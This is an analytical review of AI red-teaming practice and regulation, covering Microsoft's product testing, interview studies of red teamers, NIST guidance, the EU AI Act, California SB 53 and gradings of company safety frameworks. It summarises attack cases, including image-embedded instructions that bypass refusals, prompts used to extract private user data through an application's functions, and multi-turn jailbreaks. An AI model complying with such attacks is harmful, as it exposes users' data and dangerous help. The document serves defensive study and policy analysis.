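They also found that simple attacks often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepts text and images usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the instructions were in an image. In another operation, the team used a series of handwritten prompts to discover an application's internal functions, get it to write code that called them, and extract private user data. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this attack, because it depended on what the application let the model do.

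Some flaws had little to do with AI. A video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, so an attacker could use a malicious file to reach the service's internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. A red team that only typed prompts into the model would have missed the problem.

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models on the same questions, but only for harms that somebody has already defined. Red teamers can look for new harms, but this takes much more human effort. Automation helps them try many variations of an attack and estimate how often it works. They still need experts to judge answers about medicine, hacking or weapons, and people from different cultures to design tests for harms that vary from place to place.

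Many of the harms the team looks for involve no attacker. It has tested how chatbots respond to users who are grieving or talk about harming themselves. It also sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times to see which gender the model gave to secretaries and bosses. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone deliberately extracts it. That is plausible for hateful or upsetting content, but not for weapons instructions, which are dangerous mainly in the hands of someone who wants them.

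"Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" ends with the lesson that securing AI systems will never be finished. The aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker, through repeated rounds of testing and repair like those Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models.

This is a company's account of its own work. It illustrates the lessons with five case studies but gives no success rates for different kinds of attack, so readers mostly have to trust the team about how well simple attacks work. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people typing messages did better than an automated attack, which supports the team's claim.

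### Who decides what to test?

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of adversarial prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the findings reflect academic research more than testing inside companies.

Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts for those that make a model fail. They cared most about the attack success rate and how much of that space they had covered. Nineteen worked only with single messages. One of the others had found that a model may refuse a dangerous question asked outright, then answer it during a longer conversation that hides the purpose.

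Ten interviewees reused other people's datasets, sometimes to compare their results fairly with earlier work. They usually adopted the earlier researchers' decisions about what counts as harm. They also inherited the datasets' weaknesses. One interviewee found that most entries in a popular dataset reworded the same harmful actions, so a model could do well on it after learning to refuse relatively few things.

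Personal judgement affected the choice of tests too. One interviewee concentrated on requests for help with illegal activities, which seemed to them more serious than fake news about celebrities. This was reasonable, but someone who later reused the dataset might not know that the tests had been chosen this way.

The interviewees often found it hard to tell whether an attack had worked. A model might refuse and then answer anyway, or give fictional instructions for a bomb. Many relied on automated judges because they had too much material to read; one had helped run a competition that produced more than two million conversations. None reported working with experts outside computer science on red teaming language models, although one said that judging instructions for poison gas requires professionals.

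### Pressure to let the defenders win

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with red teamers and people in related jobs in China. It reports both 15 and 17 interviews, apparently because the researchers used two early ones to refine their questions. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red teaming experience.

Companies usually brought in red teamers after building the software, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding could delay the launch. One red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

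Another practitioner had tested an AI weather system. His team got it to produce false disaster information, and managers at first thought they could use this to promote the product on social media. The team also found a way to pause the system's sensors. He said the managers became furious and ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the underlying flaw.

Official requirements narrowed some testing. A red teamer at a social media company worked from assigned lists of keywords, and his team discussed nothing beyond them. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat those terms. Such a test assumes the attacker wants a forbidden word, but a person can get dangerous help without using or receiving any word on the list.

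An engineer at an online shopping company described a strategy of being the second least compliant company in the industry. The least compliant company would attract regulators' attention, and the safest would have to give its customers a worse experience.

Red teams also had little power. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another team consisted of four part-time interns. Staff who worked closely with the developers tended to look for flaws where the developers already expected them. Several red teamers said their companies gave them little help coping with disturbing content. One said managers gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography to women, whom they thought less likely to quit.

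This evidence comes from interviews with red teamers, who may consider their findings more important than their managers do. The interviews also can't show how common these problems are, in China or elsewhere. But any company that tests a product just before launch has a similar reason to hope for good results.

### Too narrow and too late

Armies originally used red teams to question a plan before anyone carried it out. AI companies mostly use them to look for flaws in a model that already exists. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that this misses much of the benefit, and recommends that red teams work on the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, a team working on the email assistant might ask whether it needs to send messages at all. Removing that feature from a plan would take much less work than removing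 it from a finished product.

This way of working could have helped the red teamers in China who arrived too late. But Majumdar and colleagues admit that it would require organisational changes and better tools, and that some cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI. They also report no trial measuring how many more flaws it would find.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teams should adopt more of the habits of cybersecurity, citing an earlier review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about conventional cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported that a team and its host agreed on the terms of a test, or that a team tried to exploit the ordinary software around a model. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. But published papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do. Microsoft's team, for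 example, attacked both AI components and ordinary software in its operations.

Sinha and colleagues recommend profiling likely attackers using threat intelligence and data from the system itself. They also want the red team and its host to agree beforehand on "rules of engagement" that set out the scope, the attacker to imitate, legal protection for the testers, and who must be told about any flaws. With such an agreement, a red teamer whose boss hinted at going easy would at least have had written terms to cite.

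Reporting a flaw to one company doesn't always keep it out of other companies' models. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI about a method of extracting a model's training data. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

### What the rules ask for

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called AI 800-1, is a draft of voluntary guidelines on deliberate misuse. Its seven objectives are to identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model, measure the risk, reduce the risk before release, respond to misuse, and disclose what the developer has done. It treats misuse risk as depending partly on attackers' motivations, resources and constraints, and covers only the risk a model adds to existing risk.

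The draft acknowledges that testing has limits. A developer may not be able to match an attacker's time, equipment or specialist knowledge, and imitating the attack realistically may be dangerous or unethical. A model can also look dangerous in a cheap test but prove much less so under realistic conditions.

NIST published this second draft in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the executive order it was partly based on. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no steps after the comment period closed on 15 March 2025. The institute that wrote the draft has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's priorities, including spreading American AI, competing with China and protecting American AI from adversaries.

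CAISI also tests models. In May 2026 the US Department of Commerce announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit their models, but Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that the announcement soon disappeared from the web.

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), companies can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. The code, published in July 2025, asks companies to name the attackers their security should withstand, including outsiders and insiders. Their tests should draw out a model's abilities as fully as a realistic misuser could, and their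 safeguards should withstand jailbreaks. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that also covers models used only inside the company. The law focuses on catastrophes, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Developers must describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The law lets them choose which attacker profiles and tests to use.

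A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

### Grading twelve frameworks

Both laws rely on developers' frameworks, so what developers have promised in them matters. Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving less credit for "may consider" than for a firm commitment, and weighted the criteria by importance. Each company's overall grade is the average of its grades in four areas. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, 34%, from area grades of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%. OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere got the lowest, 8%.

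| Area | Median score | Score from combining companies' best practices | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | No company commits to a process for finding new kinds of risk |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | No company proves that its safeguards are sufficient |
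| Governance | 20% | 75% | Eight companies describe no executive in charge of risk |

The overall median score was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could promise far more without developing new practices.

Attackers get little attention in the frameworks. Ten companies scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers' growing abilities. Five showed no awareness that tests should draw out a model's abilities with methods that match what attackers could use. Such a company might follow its framework correctly and still underestimate a model because it tested with weaker methods than attackers have.

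The grades measure written promises. Microsoft scored 7% for identifying risks, tied for last place, although its red team regularly explores unfamiliar harms. A company can also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results. The graders checked whether a commitment existed, so a company could get credit for a capability threshold that was too high to be useful.

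SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check it. Anthropic's grade is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

### The attacker each side expects

Microsoft's team mostly expects attackers to use ordinary access and simple methods, and it also plans for users who mean no harm. Laws and frameworks focus on people who could cause mass harm. OpenAI's framework, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that prepared only for the people Microsoft's team expects might never hire a biologist to test its model, while one that prepared only for mass harm might overlook an attacker who targets a former partner.

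Both sides often fail to describe the attacker they have in mind. Sinha and colleagues complain that jailbreak researchers tend to leave the attacker implicit and ignore easier ways of getting the same content, such as a web search. Zhang's survey showed that developers' frameworks are often just as vague. The EU code improves on this by having companies name the attackers their security must withstand, but testers can't tell from a name how much time or money to assume an attacker has.

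### What counts as evidence?

A practitioner's best evidence is an attack that someone else can repeat. This standard works well for a flaw like the one in FFmpeg but is harder to apply to harmful answers, because a model may respond differently each time and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful.

Regulators have a harder problem because they want evidence that a disaster won't happen. No list of failed attacks can prove this, so policy-led work also relies on thresholds, documents and outside reviews, which can be too vague to check. Stelling and colleagues want measurable standards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

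Such a standard would improve on "acceptable risk", but it is incomplete without an attacker profile. Even a 1% chance per attempt soon adds up for a persistent attacker. A company could also meet the standard by testing with old jailbreaks. The standard would have to specify how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacker can adapt, and who judges the answers. Regulators would need red teamers to help write it and to update it when attacks change.

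### Speed of revision

A red team can test a new attack the day it hears about it, whereas NIST took about six months to produce the second draft of AI 800-1 after releasing the first in July 2024. In May 2026 a NIST official acknowledged that the agency's standards can't keep up with technologies like AI, according to Washington Technology. The official described forthcoming cybersecurity guidance as a basic playbook that suppliers could use to keep strengthening their defences. This seems a sensible division of labour, because advice such as limiting an agent's permissions should last longer than a list of jailbreaks.

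Practitioners' datasets can be out of date too. The practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reused datasets such as AdvBench, which dates from 2023, so developers have had plenty of time to train their models to refuse its prompts.

Developers can revise their own frameworks quickly, but they can also use a revision to weaken a promise. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for some of the changes they tracked. They contrast this with Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally but explained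 its reasons at length.

When a company explains publicly why it has weakened a promise, critics can respond to its reasons, though the explanation doesn't make the weaker promise safer. Laws are slower to change, which is a problem when attacks are new but helps when a company wants to relax a rule just before a launch.

### Disasters nobody has seen

Practitioners learn most from failures that happen often. If Microsoft's 80 operations were a random sample of all possible operations and none revealed a certain kind of failure, the rule of three would give the team 95% confidence only that the failure would appear in fewer than about 4% of operations. A failure below that rate could still matter a great deal if each occurrence killed thousands of people.

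Policy-led work can address a kind of disaster before the first one happens. For example, California's SB 53 asks developers how they would prevent an AI-assisted attack that kills 50 people. This ability is a strong argument for starting with outcomes when the worst outcome is irreversible.

The weakness of a policy-led approach is that somebody has to think of the harmful outcome first. Most of the twelve frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk, usually including weapons and cyberattacks. Nine of the companies scored zero on committing to look for unknown risks, and none of the others scored above 10%. Practitioners can help because open-ended tests sometimes reveal harms that nobody had listed. For example, existing safety benchmarks didn't cover harms from new abilities such as persuasion, so Microsoft's team began to examine how models could persuade people to take risks. A law could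 require some open-ended testing as well as tests for named disasters, although a regulator would find it harder to judge whether a company had made a serious effort at the open-ended testing.

### Who can make a company act?

A red team usually has no power to fix what it finds. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams are responsible for reducing them. This lets the red team concentrate on attacks, but means that somebody else decides whether a finding justifies a delay.

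Laws give outsiders some influence over that decision, and how much depends partly on the penalty. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, less than an hour of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is at least 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for the same company. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks.

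Practitioners have reason to worry that rules will turn testing into paperwork. China's keyword lists are a good example, and the engineer who aimed for second-to-last place described a rational response to weak enforcement. But these are a few people's accounts of one country's rules, so they don't show that regulation generally makes testing worse.

Voluntary promises have problems too. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI committed to publish safety frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues list six companies that had not done so. Rules also create work that might not otherwise happen. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who was testing models against the AI Act's requirements. That is one person's explanation of a research project, and comparing how much companies test before and after a law takes effect would give better evidence.

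A rule can also protect the people who run tests without telling them which attacks to try. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. A law could require that promise and give internal red teams a way to report serious findings to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. A manager could still ignore a finding, but would have more trouble hiding it. Such a rule would need fewer updates than a list of required tests, because it would apply to any new attack the testers thought of.
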